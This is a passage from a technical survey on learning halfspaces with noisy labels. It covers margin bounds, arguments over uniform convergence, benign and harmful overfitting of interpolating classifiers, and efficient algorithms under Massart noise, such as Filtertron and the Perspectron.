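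Chatterji and Long's model is close to this case. They assume at least on the order of n² log n features, which makes the training inputs nearly orthogonal, and their other assumptions keep the training margin at order 1/√n. They say that with label noise, margin bounds are "not an obvious answer" to why maximum-margin classifiers predict well, and analyse the classifier directly instead.

The soft-margin bound is more useful for a classifier that ignores the flips. For the clean halfspace with g set just below γ, only the flipped training examples fall short of the margin. They are about a fraction η of the sample, so the bound is about η + 1/(γ√n). With γ = 0.2 and η = 0.1, this is 0.15 at n = 10,000 and 0.105 at n = 1,000,000, ignoring constants. The bound approaches the floor as n grows, but halving the gap takes four times as much data.

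The same bound limits how many training examples can have large margins under an interpolating classifier. The classifier's noisy error is at least η, so for any margin g, the share of training examples with margin at most g must be at least η − 1/(g√n), ignoring constants. At η = 0.1 and g = 0.2, this share is at least 5% for n = 10,000 and 9.5% for n = 1,000,000. As n grows, the minimum share approaches η, the fraction of labels that are flipped.

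Larsen and Schalburg's bound replaces the soft-margin term with one whose main part is √(L · ln(e/L))/(g√n), where L is the share of training examples with margin at most g. At L = 0.1 this is only 0.57 times 1/(g√n). Grønlund and colleagues proved a matching lower bound in 2020, which shows that for some distributions there is a constant probability that some halfspace has a true error this far above L. The 1/√n rate is therefore not a weakness of the proof. But a sensible learner might not choose that halfspace, so the result does not rule out faster learning.

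### How many examples it takes to approach the floor

Margin bounds converge slowly because they estimate a classifier's error. A learner only has to find out which classifier is better, which takes less data.

Suppose every label flips with probability 0.10 and there are 10,000 training examples. The true rule makes about 1,000 mistakes on the noisy labels, with a standard deviation of 30. A second classifier whose noisy error is 0.001 above the floor makes about 10 more. On the same sample, the two disagree on only 0.001/0.8 = 0.00125 of the inputs, or 12 to 13 examples. Their mistakes on all other examples are the same and cancel in the comparison, so the difference between their mistake counts is about 10 with a standard deviation of only 3.5. If each classifier had a separate test sample, the random variation of 30 would hide this difference.

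Hanashiro and colleagues attribute the fast rate under Massart noise mainly to a bound on variance. A classifier with excess noisy error ε can disagree with the true rule on at most a fraction ε/(1 − 2η) of examples, which also limits the variance of the difference between their errors. Bernstein's inequality gives tighter limits on an average when the variance is small, so about 1/((1 − 2η)ε) examples are enough to reject one such classifier. Rejecting all of them at once takes more examples, by a factor that grows with the logarithm of their number. A margin keeps this factor at order 1/γ², up to logarithmic factors.

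Diakonikolas and Zarifis derive the resulting guarantee from the work of Massart and Nédélec. With margin γ and Massart noise, about

1/((1 − 2η)γ²ε)

examples are enough for a noisy error of OPT + ε, if computing time is unlimited. For γ = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, ignoring constants and logarithms, that is 12,500 examples at a cap of 0.10 and 50,000 at a cap of 0.40, compared with 10,000 for clean labels. Getting within 0.01 of the floor through the soft-margin term 1/(γ√n) would take a million.

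The margin affects only the number of examples a learner needs. If users get 10% of their marks wrong at random, the learner ends up at a noisy error of 0.10 whether the clean halfspace has a margin of 0.1 or 0.4, but the wider margin requires only a sixteenth of the data.

No learner can do much better. Chandrasekaran and colleagues credit Massart and Nédélec with a lower bound of order 1/(γ²ε) on the number of examples, up to logarithms. For halfspaces in d dimensions without a margin, Massart and Nédélec also prove that the logarithm in their upper bound is necessary. With h = 1 − 2η, the expected excess over the floor is in the worst case at least of order

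(1 − h) · (d/(nh)) · (1 + ln(nh²/d)).

They do not know whether the factor 1 − h can be removed. It equals 2η, so this lower bound goes to zero as the labels become clean.

The fast rate requires a cap on the noise at each input, and a low floor alone is not enough. Massart and Nédélec compare their result with one by Devroye and Lugosi, who assume only that the floor has a known value L₀. The worst-case excess is then of order √(L₀V/n), up to a logarithmic factor, where V is the VC dimension. With V = 100, n = 10,000 and a floor of 0.1, this is about 0.032, while a Massart cap of 0.10 gives about 0.0125. The gap widens with more data because the first falls as 1/√n and the second roughly as 1/n. In the worst distributions for Devroye and Lugosi's result, q is close to 1/2 on some inputs. An adversary with a total budget can create such inputs by flipping just under half the labels on a fifth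 of the mail, which makes the majority label there very hard to determine.

Unlimited computing time is a strong assumption, because the learner has to find the halfspace with the fewest mistakes on the noisy sample. The polynomial-time algorithms that Diakonikolas and Zarifis discuss guarantee only an error of η + ε, where η is the noise cap. Their own algorithm needs about 1/(γ²ε²) examples.

### The dispute over uniform convergence

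The soft-margin bound is an example of uniform convergence, a guarantee that training error and true error are close for every classifier in some class at once. Many researchers have tried to use uniform convergence to explain why large neural networks predict well. Networks that interpolate noisy labels are hard to explain this way, because their training error is zero while their error on new noisy data must be above zero.

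*Fit without fear* (Belkin, 2021) turns this into a numerical test. Suppose that the clean labels are certain and a share q of them is replaced by coin tosses, so the flip rate is q/2. An interpolating classifier's noisy error then exceeds its training error by at least q/2. A bound on this gap must be at least q/2 to be correct and below 1/2 to be better than guessing. At q = 0.8 it must lie between 0.4 and 0.5, a range that spans a factor of only 1.25, and typical bounds have constants and logarithms much larger than that. Yet Belkin, Ma and Mandal (2018) found in experiments that some interpolating kernel machines, which predict from a weighted sum of similarities to the training inputs, come close to the floor even at this noise level.

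Belkin also finds it hard to see how a measure of a classifier's complexity could depend on the noise level in the right way. His argument suggests that a useful bound is unlikely at high noise, but does not prove it impossible. The argument is much weaker at low noise, because with a flip rate of 0.01, a bound could be 50 times too large and still beat guessing.

Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, prove a failure in an example with no label noise at all. Each input has a few signal features that determine the label and D noise features drawn from a Gaussian distribution, where D is much larger than n. One pass of gradient descent produces a linear classifier whose weights on the noise features are the sum of y times the noise part over all training examples. The signal contributes 4y to the classifier's output on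 every input. The noise contributes:

- about 32y on a training example, because the example's own noise is part of the weights, so the total is about 36y and the label is fitted;
- a random amount with mean zero on a new input, with a standard deviation of about 1 when D = 1000n, so the prediction is almost always right;
- about −32y on a training example whose noise features have all changed sign, so the total is about −28y and the prediction is wrong.

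The classifier therefore has almost no error on new inputs but gets every example wrong in a mirrored copy of its own training set. Because the Gaussian distribution is symmetric, this mirrored set is just as likely as the original. A uniform convergence bound may exclude a small share of unlucky samples, but it must exclude the same ones for every classifier, and each classifier has its own mirrored set. So the bound has to allow for a gap of nearly 1, even if the class contains only classifiers that the algorithm produces, all with tiny errors.

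With the inputs scaled to length 1, the training margin in this example is about 1/√n, the same as for orthogonal inputs, so the separation bound is vacuous here too, even though the Bayes error floor is zero.

Nagarajan and Kolter note that their proof applies only to two-sided bounds, which also limit how far training error can exceed true error, and that uniform convergence may still work for training with explicit regularisation. *Max-Margin Works while Large Margin Fails* (2022) shows a further problem with margin bounds that divide a fixed quantity by a power of the training margin. In a high-dimensional linear problem, such a bound stays above a constant with probability close to 1/2, even for the maximum-margin classifier. For regression, where the labels are numbers, *Failures of model-dependent generalization bounds for least-norm interpolation* (2020) shows that bounds of a commonly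 proved type must sometimes be very loose for the smallest weight vector that fits the data.

Two replies keep uniform convergence but apply it differently. Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019, *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*) accept that it fails for the interpolating predictor itself. They apply it instead to a surrogate, which in linear regression is the smallest weight vector that fits the noiseless training labels. The interpolator's error is then the sum of three parts: the surrogate's training error on the noisy labels, the gap between the surrogate's true and training errors, and the extra error from fitting the noise. Uniform convergence has to control only the gap. The surrogate's training error is close to the noise variance σ², which is the floor for squared error, so the floor appears explicitly in the calculation. But nobody could compute this surrogate from the noisy data,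 so it is useful only in the proof.

Koehler, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators*, instead restrict the class to predictors with zero training error. For linear regression with Gaussian data, they prove that every interpolator with weights of length at most B has a squared error of at most about B²T/n, where T is the average squared length of an input. This has the same form as the separation bound, with B in the place of 1/g, but the leading constant is almost exactly 1. If the noise is spread over enough directions, some interpolator has weights no longer than about |w*| + σ√(n/T), where w* is the true weight vector. The error of the shortest interpolator is therefore at most about

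(σ + |w*|√(T/n))².

With σ² = 0.09, |w*| = 1, T = 1 and n = 10,000, this is 0.096, just above the floor of 0.09. The complexity measure rises with the noise level, as it should, because fitting noisier labels takes a weight vector with a larger norm. Koehler and colleagues say that the 2020 impossibility result does not contradict theirs, because the bounds it rules out cannot use the fact that the training error is small. Their proof requires Gaussian inputs, although they know of no reason why the result should not hold more widely. The result concerns squared error in regression, so it does not settle classification with flipped labels.

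*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) argues that none of this contradicts the classical theory, because the classical theorems are about simple classes of models or algorithms that trade simplicity against fit, and interpolation with a rich class involves neither.

Bounds based on information have the same problem as bounds based on training error. Nikolaou (2026), in *What Interpolators Store and What They Express*, proves that every interpolating classifier stores the same amount of label noise, because anyone who has the classifier and the training inputs can read off all the training labels. In one of his experiments, the floor is 0.15, and both a random forest and a single full-depth decision tree fit nearly all of 4,096 noisy labels. The forest's noisy error is 0.005 above the floor, while the tree's is 0.131 above. Nikolaou attributes the difference to the forest's predictions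 at new inputs changing far less than the tree's when each is trained on a different sample.

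## Maximum-margin classifiers that fit flipped labels and still approach the floor

In high dimensions, a halfspace can fit every flipped training label and still have a noisy error close to the floor, as Nikolaou's forest does. Researchers call this benign overfitting. Chatterji and Long proved that the maximum-margin classifier can have a noisy error close to η even when an adversary chooses which labels to flip. Their result requires inputs with far more dimensions than there are training examples.

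### Two clouds of points

In their model, the clean label ỹ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The input is x = ỹμ + q, where μ is a fixed vector in p dimensions and q is random noise. The inputs form two clouds, one around μ and one around −μ, and the length ‖μ‖ measures the signal strength. In the simplest version, q is standard Gaussian. The model also covers other light-tailed noise, as long as q is a rotation of a vector with independent coordinates and its average squared length is at least a constant times p. An adversary then changes only the labels, within a total variation budget of η, before the learner draws n examples.

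The clouds overlap slightly. With Gaussian noise, the best rule predicts the sign of μ · x. Its clean error is about 2% at ‖μ‖ = 2 and about 3 in 10 million at ‖μ‖ = 5.

Chatterji and Long prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the training sample, some halfspace fits all the noisy labels and the maximum-margin one satisfies

noisy error ≤ η + exp(−c‖μ‖⁴/p),

where c is a constant. They assume that

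- η is below a small constant, whose value they do not work out;
- n is at least a constant times log(1/δ);
- p is at least a constant times n² log(n/δ), and at least a constant times n‖μ‖²;
- ‖μ‖² is at least a constant times log(n/δ).

The condition on p makes the training inputs nearly orthogonal to each other. The last condition puts most inputs well on the correct side of the best hyperplane.

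The bound is useful only when ‖μ‖⁴ is much larger than p. Suppose only s of the p features carry signal, each with the same strength. Then ‖μ‖² is proportional to s, and s must be large compared with √p. With a million features, several thousand weakly informative ones can be enough. Jiashun Jin showed in 2009 that when n is fixed and s is at most of order √p, learning is impossible in this setting even with clean labels. The maximum-margin classifier therefore works for almost every s at which learning is possible.

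The classifier does not need to be closely aligned with μ. Chatterji and Long compare the classifier to a vote among 100 independent experts who are each right 75% of the time. If someone reverses 25 of the votes, the majority is still right more than 95% of the time.

### How extra dimensions absorb the flips

An idealised case shows how a halfspace can fit a wrong label with little increase in test error. Suppose the noise vectors q₁, …, qₙ of the training inputs all have squared length p and are at right angles to each other and to μ. The maximum-margin classifier is the shortest weight vector w for which y(w · x) is at least 1 on every training example.

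Write a for w · μ. The signal part of the input contributes a to y(w · x) on an unflipped example and −a on a flipped one. The example's own noise vector has to supply the rest, which is 1 − a or 1 + a. Because the noise vectors are orthogonal, w can include the right amount of each without affecting the other examples. If a share η of the training labels is flipped, the squared length of w is

‖w‖² = a²/‖μ‖² + (n/p) · [(1 − η)(1 − a)² + η(1 + a)²],

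and the value of a that minimises it is

a = (1 − 2η) · n‖μ‖²/(p + n‖μ‖²).

Take n = 100, p = 100,000 and ‖μ‖ = 10, with ten labels flipped. Then a is about 0.073 and ‖w‖ about 0.031. The value of y(w · x) on a training example, and of ỹ(w · x) on a new input, is made up as follows:

| Kind of input | From the signal | From the noise |
|---|---|---|
| Unflipped training example | 0.073 | 0.927 |
| Flipped training example | −0.073 | 1.073 |
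| New input | 0.073 | Random, with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.031 |

The signal looks negligible on the training set because each example's own noise accounts for nearly all of its score. On a new input that contribution disappears, and the signal is 2.4 standard deviations above zero. With Gaussian noise, the clean error is therefore about 0.9%, compared with 0.13% if no labels had been flipped. If new labels also flip at random with probability 0.10, the noisy error is 0.107 and the floor is 0.10.

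Chatterji and Long liken the irrelevant features to slack variables, which in a soft-margin classifier let some training examples violate the margin. Each flipped example has a direction that other examples barely share. The classifier can use that direction to fit the wrong label, and a new input has almost no component along it.

Nikolaou constructs a learner that takes this separation to the extreme. It stores all the training labels, including the wrong ones, and returns the stored label whenever a training input reappears. For other inputs, it takes a majority vote among training examples that share the one informative feature. In the experiment with the forest and the tree, this learner's noisy error was 0.001 above the floor. The noisy error was 0.064 above the floor for gradient boosting, which adds up many small trees, and 0.125 for copying the label of the nearest training example.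 All of them fitted nearly every training label.

### Why the flipped examples cannot take over the training

Real inputs are only nearly orthogonal, and an adversary can choose flips that reinforce each other. Chatterji and Long have to deal with both problems in their proof.

They first pair each noisy example with a clean one that has the same input, which shows that the noisy error is at most η plus the clean error. For a new input, ỹ(w · x) has mean w · μ and varies around it by an amount of order ‖w‖. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how often a sum of independent terms strays far from its mean, gives

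clean error ≤ exp(−c(w · μ)²/‖w‖²).

It remains to show that w · μ is at least of order ‖w‖ · ‖μ‖²/√p. This is hard to do directly because the maximum-margin classifier has no general formula.

Chatterji and Long avoid this by studying gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the weights in the direction that lowers a loss fastest. They use the exponential loss, which for weights v is the sum of exp(−y(v · x)) over the training examples. Soudry and colleagues proved in 2018 that when some halfspace fits all the labels, the weights grow without limit but their direction converges to that of the maximum-margin classifier. To see why, suppose two examples have margins of 1 and 2 in the current direction. Once the weights have length 10, their losses are e⁻¹⁰ and e⁻²⁰, so the closer example has about 22,000 times as much influence on the next step. Eventually only the examples closest to the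 hyperplane affect the direction, and it settles where their margin is as large as possible. The same holds for the more common logistic loss, so the theorem also describes logistic regression trained for long enough without regularisation.

This convergence seems dangerous when labels are wrong. Flipped examples are the hardest to fit, so they might end up with nearly all the loss and determine the final direction. Near-orthogonality prevents this. A step of size α changes the value of y(v · x) on an example in two ways:

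- The example's own term raises it by about αp times the example's current loss.
- The other n − 1 examples change it through their inner products with this one, which are at most of order ‖μ‖² + √(p log(n/δ)).

Under the assumption on p, the contributions of the other examples add up to much less than the example's own term, as long as the losses are comparable. An unusually large loss therefore falls faster than the rest. By induction over the steps, the ratio between any two losses stays below a constant throughout training.

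Let R be the total loss. In each step, an unflipped example adds at least α‖μ‖²/2 times its loss to v · μ, and a flipped one subtracts at most 3α‖μ‖²/2 times its loss. If the flipped examples account for at most an eighth of R, the step adds at least α‖μ‖²R/4 in total. This condition requires η to be small, because the flipped examples are about a fraction η of the sample and each may have a loss several times the average. The same step increases ‖v‖ by at most a constant times α√p · R. Dividing the bound on the increase in v · μ by the bound on the increase in ‖v‖ gives the alignment that the proof needs.

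The bounded ratio has another consequence. Since the weights grow without limit while the losses stay within a constant factor of each other, all the training examples must end up at the same distance from the hyperplane. The maximum-margin classifier is then also the shortest weight vector that fits the labels as numbers, with w · x exactly equal to y. That vector does have a formula. Cao, Gu and Belkin (2021), in *Risk Bounds for Over-parameterized Maximum Margin Classification on Sub-Gaussian Mixtures*, proved the equivalence for data without flips and used it to get a clean error of at most

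exp(−c · n‖μ‖⁴/(n‖μ‖² + p))

when the noise has the same variance in every direction. They also proved lower bounds that match up to constants.

When p is larger than n‖μ‖², their exponent is better than Chatterji and Long's by a factor of n. The older proof loses this factor when it bounds the length of v, because it adds the lengths of n vectors as if they all pointed the same way, while the length of a sum of n orthogonal vectors grows only as √n. In the example with 100 training inputs, ‖μ‖⁴/p is 0.1, which gives no useful guarantee, while n‖μ‖⁴/p is 10.

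### What the theorem gives for each way of spending the budget

Chatterji and Long note that their proof also bounds the clean error by e = exp(−c‖μ‖⁴/p), without the η term. This bound holds however the adversary distributes the flips. Clean and noisy error differ by at most the share of labels flipped, and the classifier nearly always predicts the clean label, so its noisy error must be within e of that share.

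If each label flips with probability η, the Bayes error floor is at least η and the classifier's error is within e of that floor. The same is true when the adversary flips half the labels on a fraction 2η of the inputs, apart from a small correction for the overlap of the clouds.

If the adversary flips fewer labels than the budget allows, the theorem applies with the smaller amount. For example, a Massart adversary with a cap of 0.01 who flips labels at that rate on 5% of inputs changes the distribution by at most 0.0005. So the noisy error is at most 0.0005 + e, and the learner doesn't need to know either number.

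If the adversary instead relabels a whole region, the floor stays close to zero, but the maximum-margin classifier does not approach it. The classifier fits the relabelled training examples but does not extend the relabelling to new inputs, so its noisy error is at least η − e. The guarantee of about η is therefore accurate.

The small clean error is consistent with Im and Grigas's worst-case result. They say a learner needs strong assumptions, and assuming that the data form two well-separated clouds in very many dimensions is a strong one.

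### A stronger signal and a sharp threshold

*Universality of Benign Overfitting in Binary Linear Classification* (Hashimoto, Volgushev and Zwiernik, 2025) weakens most of the assumptions about the inputs. The noise can have heavy tails, with finite moments only slightly above the second, and some inputs can be much longer than others. The signal can be arbitrarily strong, and the flip rate can be any constant below 1/2. But the flips must be random, with the same probability for every label, so the result does not cover adversarial flips. The result can also require more dimensions. With finite fourth moments and inputs of similar length, the sufficient condition is p of order n³, compared with n² log n for Chatterji and Long.

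For noise with the same variance in every direction and inputs of similar length, their bound is

noisy error ≤ η + (c/(1 − 2η)²) · (ηn/p + 1/‖μ‖² + p/(n‖μ‖⁴)).

The last two terms vanish as the signal gets stronger, but ηn/p does not. The orthogonal case shows why. Moving the clouds further apart makes the unflipped examples easier to fit and the flipped ones harder, so w · μ cannot exceed 1 − 2η. The squared length of w cannot fall below 4η(1 − η)n/p, because w must also fit labels that disagree with the signal. Without flips, ‖w‖ would shrink towards zero as the signal grew.

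The clean error depends on the ratio (w · μ)/‖w‖, the distance from μ to the hyperplane. For n = 100 and p = 100,000, the formulas for the orthogonal case give:

| Signal ‖μ‖ | Ratio without flips | Ratio with 10% of labels flipped |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 10 | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| 30 | 21 | 14 |
| 100 | 95 | 36 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 42 |

With Gaussian noise, a ratio of 14 already makes the clean error negligible, so the ceiling of 42 has no practical effect. With heavy tails, the general bound on the clean error falls only as the inverse square of the ratio and is about 0.03% at the ceiling. Hashimoto and colleagues prove lower bounds that contain the same ηn/p term, so the term is not an artefact of their proof. It goes to zero when p grows faster than n, so it does not prevent benign overfitting.

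The behaviour with flips begins to differ from the behaviour without them at a signal of about √(p/n), which is 32 in this example. Whether benign overfitting happens depends on a lower threshold, (p/n)^(1/4). Hashimoto and colleagues prove, for a class of noise built from Gaussian variables and in sufficiently many dimensions, that the noisy error converges to η if ‖μ‖ grows faster than (p/n)^(1/4). If ‖μ‖ grows no faster than that, the noisy error remains above η by a constant.

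In the example this threshold is 5.6. At that signal strength, the ratio is about 0.78, the clean error is about 22% and the noisy error is about 27%. The best possible rule has a clean error of about 1 in 100 million, so the floor is still 10%. The two classes hardly overlap, but 100 examples are too few to find the direction that separates them. Jin's impossibility result concerns the same scaling when n is fixed, which suggests the failure is not specific to the maximum-margin classifier.

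The threshold changes if the noise is stronger in some directions than in others. Cao and colleagues, again without flips and with n fixed, let the variance in the kth direction fall as k^(−α). For α between 1/2 and 1, the signal strength their classifier needs stays within a constant factor of what is needed to separate the clouds, however many dimensions there are.

These theorems concern hyperplanes through the origin, but halfspaces in practice usually have an adjustable threshold, or bias term. Chatterji and Long left it out because the best classifier in their model has a threshold of zero. Kondo (2025), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Classifiers with a Bias Term*, adds it to Hashimoto and colleagues' model. A bias term is equivalent to an extra feature that equals 1 on every input, which makes the inputs slightly less orthogonal. When the noise has equal variance in every direction,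 the conditions for benign overfitting do not change. Otherwise, Kondo's proof can require a larger total variance, by an amount proportional to 1/η. It seems odd that rarer flips would require more dimensions, and Kondo acknowledges that the extra conditions may come from the method of proof.

### Where fitting every label does harm

Benign overfitting depends on having enough directions in which to fit the flipped labels with little effect on predictions for new points. In *Minimax Optimal Early-Stopped Gradient Descent for Gaussian Mixture Classification*, Buna, Liu and Rebeschini (2026) study two Gaussian clouds with random label flips when the number of dimensions is only about n log n and the noise is concentrated in relatively few of them. They prove that every halfspace that fits all the training labels, including the maximum-margin one, can then have a noisy error that exceeds the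 floor by at least order 1/log n.

Gradient descent does much better if it stops before it fits the flipped labels. When the noise variance in the ith direction falls as 1/i², the excess at the right stopping time is of order n^(−2/3), and no method can improve on this rate. Ignoring constants, early stopping needs about 90 examples to get within 0.05 of the floor, while interpolation needs nearly 500 million. But the stopping rule in the proof uses the length of the ideal weight vector, which is unknown in practice.

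The choice of halfspace also matters. Chen and El Alaoui (2026), in *How abundant are good interpolators?*, study all the halfspaces that fit a given training set when the signal is constant and n is a small fixed fraction of the number of dimensions. They add no flips, but their clouds overlap. All but an exponentially small share of these halfspaces have almost the same error, which is higher than gradient descent's over a wide range of settings. Theisen, Klusowski and Mahoney (2021) had concluded that good interpolating classifiers are abundant. Chen and El Alaoui trace the disagreement to an assumption in the earlier analysis that holds only when the distance between the clouds grows with the dimension.

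If the dimension stays fixed while n grows, fitting the flipped labels can keep the error above the Bayes floor. *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (Karhadkar, Sietsema and colleagues, 2026) studies smooth functions that pass through every noisy label. It uses a Sobolev norm, which combines the size of a function with the size of its derivatives, to measure complexity. For a range of smoothness levels, the paper proves that every interpolating function whose norm is within a constant factor of the smallest possible has an excess error above a positive constant, however large n is.

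In d dimensions, n training inputs lie roughly n^(−1/d) apart. A smooth function that fits a wrong label must stay near that label over a neighbourhood whose width is proportional to this spacing and whose volume is therefore of order 1/n. A constant share of the n labels is wrong, so the number of these neighbourhoods grows in proportion to n, and together they cover a constant share of the input space even as each one shrinks.

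Karhadkar and colleagues' theorem covers losses such as squared error. It does not directly limit 0-1 error, because a function can be some distance from the best prediction and still have the right sign. It also does not apply to halfspaces, which in a fixed dimension cannot fit a large sample with random flips. But the same harm occurs in classification with the nearest-neighbour rule. Suppose the input determines the clean label and flips are random. The rule predicts a new input's label by copying the noisy label of a very close training example, which is wrong with probability η. That prediction disagrees with the new input's own noisy label with probability 2η(1 − η). At η = 0.10, the noisy error therefore approaches 0.18 as the sample grows, while the floor is 0.10.

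## Efficient algorithms that reach the noise cap

The results on maximum-margin classifiers hold only for inputs of a particular kind, but other algorithms learn halfspaces under Massart noise for any distribution of inputs. Their running time is polynomial in the number of features, 1/γ and 1/ε. They guarantee a noisy error of at most η + ε, where η is the cap on each input's flip probability.

The guarantee exceeds the floor by η − OPT. This gap is zero if every label flips at the full rate, but it is 0.095 in the earlier example, where labels flip at the cap of 0.10 on only 5% of inputs. There is strong evidence that no polynomial-time algorithm can close this gap for every distribution of inputs.

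Finding an efficient algorithm that reaches even η took three decades. Sloan asked in 1988 whether an efficient algorithm could learn disjunctions (rules such as "spam if any of these words appears") under this noise, and Edith Cohen asked the same about halfspaces in 1997. Until 2019, no efficient algorithm was known to reach even 49% noisy error on a disjunction when each label flips with probability at most 1%. Diakonikolas and colleagues solved the problem that year for all halfspaces. Earlier algorithms had reached OPT + ε, but only for special inputs, such as points spread uniformly over a sphere.

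### Why fewer flips can make learning harder

A Massart adversary can break algorithms for random noise by removing flips, because these algorithms rely on knowing how the noise affects each label. With labels of +1 and −1, random flips at a 10% rate multiply the average of y · G(x) by 0.8 for every function G of the input, so a learner can divide by 0.8 to recover the clean average. Under Massart noise, the factor is 1 − 2η(x), which varies across inputs in a way the learner does not know. Chen and colleagues say that algorithms for random noise are almost always "overtuned" to a fixed noise rate.

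The problem also affects the losses that learners minimise. Finding the halfspace with the fewest mistakes is computationally hard in general, so efficient algorithms usually minimise a convex loss instead, because moving downhill on a convex function leads to its lowest point. The *Leaky-ReLU loss* has a parameter λ, which is set close to η. For a weight vector w and an example (x, y), it equals

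- (1 − λ)|w · x| if w misclassifies the example;
- −λ|w · x| if w classifies it correctly.

Let err(w, x) be the probability that the noisy label of x disagrees with w's prediction. Averaged over the noisy labels of x, the loss is

(err(w, x) − λ) · |w · x|.

Without the factor |w · x|, the average over all inputs would be the noisy error minus λ, so minimising the loss would minimise the noisy error. The factor makes the loss convex, but it also gives more weight to inputs far from the hyperplane.

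Suppose 70% of inputs are at the point A = (1, 0) and 30% at B = (−0.1, 0.1), and both have the clean label +1. Some halfspace classifies both correctly with a margin of 0.09. Let λ = 0.10. If every label flips with probability 0.10, an input adds nothing to the loss when w classifies it correctly and 0.8|w · x| when w misclassifies it, so the halfspaces with the lowest loss classify both points correctly.

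With no flips, a correct prediction lowers the loss by 0.1|w · x|, so moving the hyperplane away from A reduces the loss. Among weight vectors of length at most 1, the minimum is at about (0.85, 0.53), which puts A at a distance of 0.85 from the hyperplane and B just on the wrong side. The minimiser therefore misclassifies 30% of the inputs, even though every label is correct.

Setting λ = 0 would solve this example, but a learner who knows only the cap cannot tell that there are no flips. Another convex loss would not work in every case either. Diakonikolas and colleagues prove that for every decreasing convex loss there is a distribution with margin γ on which the minimiser has a noisy error of at least the smaller of η/(8γ) and 1/2. For a cap of η = 0.10 and a margin of γ = 0.025, this bound is 1/2, which is no better than guessing.

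Their proof has two cases. A loss that gives substantial credit for correct predictions can fail even with no flips, as in the example. If the loss gives very little credit, it can fail when only the labels of distant inputs flip. Each of these flipped labels incurs a large penalty, so minimising the loss moves the hyperplane closer to the distant inputs, which puts other inputs on the wrong side.

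### A different halfspace for each region

The minimiser in the example is wrong about B but right about A, which is much further from its hyperplane. The 2019 algorithm of Diakonikolas and colleagues uses this pattern. It sets λ = η + ε and repeats three steps:

1. Run gradient descent on the Leaky-ReLU loss over the remaining inputs, until the loss of w is at most −γε/2.
2. Find a distance T beyond which w makes the smallest share of mistakes, while keeping at least a fraction γε of the remaining inputs beyond it.
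3. Use w to classify the inputs beyond T, remove them and return to the first step. Stop when less than a fraction ε of all inputs remains.

The first step can always succeed because the clean halfspace has loss at most −γε. Its error at every input is at most η, which is ε below λ, and every input lies at least γ from its hyperplane.

A suitable T exists because the Leaky-ReLU loss is negative. An input at distance 0.3 lies beyond every threshold from 0 to 0.3, so |w · x| measures the range of thresholds that the input passes. The loss is therefore the sum of err(w, x) − λ over the inputs beyond T, added up over all values of T. If the error beyond every threshold were above λ, this total would be positive. Since it is negative, the error must be below λ beyond at least one threshold.

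In the example, the first round classifies A and leaves B, which the second round classifies correctly on its own. The final classifier is a list of halfspaces with thresholds, and it labels a new input using the first halfspace whose threshold the input passes.

The argument uses the Massart cap only to show that the clean halfspace has a negative loss on whatever inputs remain. An adversary with a total budget could break the argument by concentrating the flips on inputs that remain after the early rounds.

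Ignoring logarithms, the number of rounds is of order 1/(γε), or 1,000 for γ = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, so the list can be long. The algorithm needs about 1/(γ³ε⁵) examples. For halfspaces without a margin, a version that first removes extreme inputs needs about d³b³/ε⁵ examples, where d is the number of features and b is the number of bits per example.

If OPT is ξ below the cap, the first round does slightly better than necessary, and the final error falls below η by an amount of order γ²ξ². With γ = 0.1 and ξ = 0.095, γ²ξ² is less than 0.0001. Diakonikolas and colleagues also prove that replacing Leaky-ReLU with another convex loss in this scheme cannot bring the guarantee below order η.

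### One halfspace for all inputs

A year later, Chen and colleagues found a polynomial-time algorithm that achieves η + ε with a single halfspace. They describe the problem as a game in which one player chooses w and the other reweights the inputs to maximize the Leaky-ReLU loss of w. The clean halfspace has a negative loss under every reweighting because its error is below λ at every input.

The second player's best move cannot be computed from a sample, since it may put all the weight on inputs too rare to appear there. Chen and colleagues therefore restrict this player to slabs, the sets of inputs within some distance r of the current hyperplane, and each slab must contain at least a fraction ε of the inputs. They prove that if the noisy error of w is at least λ + 2ε, then w has a non-negative loss on some slab. The clean halfspace has a loss of at most −γε on the same slab. Because the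 loss is convex, a small step against its gradient brings w closer to the clean weight vector w*.

In the example, a slab of width r = 0.05 around the bad hyperplane contains only B. The loss on this slab is positive, and a gradient step moves w towards B. The algorithm, Filtertron, finds the worst slab, takes a gradient step and repeats until w does well enough on a test sample. The 2019 impossibility result covers only a single fixed loss, so it does not apply to Filtertron, whose loss changes with w.

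Filtertron needs many examples. Diakonikolas and Zarifis explain that a slab may contain only a fraction ε of the inputs, so collecting one useful example can take 1/ε draws. The algorithm must also estimate the loss to within γε in each of about 1/γ² steps. In total, it needs on the order of 1/(γ⁴ε³) examples.

Chen and colleagues use similar ideas to convert any classifier into a halfspace whose noisy error is at most ε higher. The learner only needs to query the original classifier. It could therefore convert a classifier with error near OPT into a halfspace that is nearly as good, so the requirement to output a halfspace is not what keeps efficient algorithms from reaching the floor.

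### The Perspectron, line by line

The Perspectron of Chandrasekaran and colleagues replaces slabs with a weight that falls smoothly with distance from the current hyperplane, so every example is useful. In the following steps, s is a small step size:

1. Set β = 1 − 2η and start with w = 0.
2. Draw an example (x, y) and compute the prediction, sign(w · x).
3. Replace w with w − s · (β · sign(w · x) − y) · x/(|w · x| + γ).
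4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for T examples, keeping every w along the way.
5. Do several such runs on fresh examples, and return the halfspace with the fewest mistakes on a separate test sample.

For η = 0.10, β is 0.8. Suppose w predicts +1 for an input x. If the noisy label is also +1, the bracket in step 3 is 0.8 − 1 = −0.2, and w moves towards x with strength 0.2. If the label is −1, the bracket is 1.8, and w moves away from x with strength 1.8. Before weighting, a mistake therefore has nine times as strong an effect on w as a correct prediction. The two effects balance when there are nine correct predictions for every mistake, which is an error of 10%. For a general cap η, the strengths are 2 − 2η for a mistake and 2η for a correct prediction, and they balance at an error of η.

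This gives some intuition for why the guarantee stops at η. Suppose no labels flip and w is wrong about 10% of inputs. The mistakes then push with a total strength of 0.1 × 1.8 = 0.18, and the correct predictions push with the same total strength, 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. A perfect halfspace exists, but these equal totals don't show that w could be better. This doesn't prove that the algorithm gets stuck, because pushes on different inputs point in different directions and may still combine to improve w.

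With η = 0 and no weight, a correct prediction would leave w unchanged, and the update would match the Perceptron's up to a constant.

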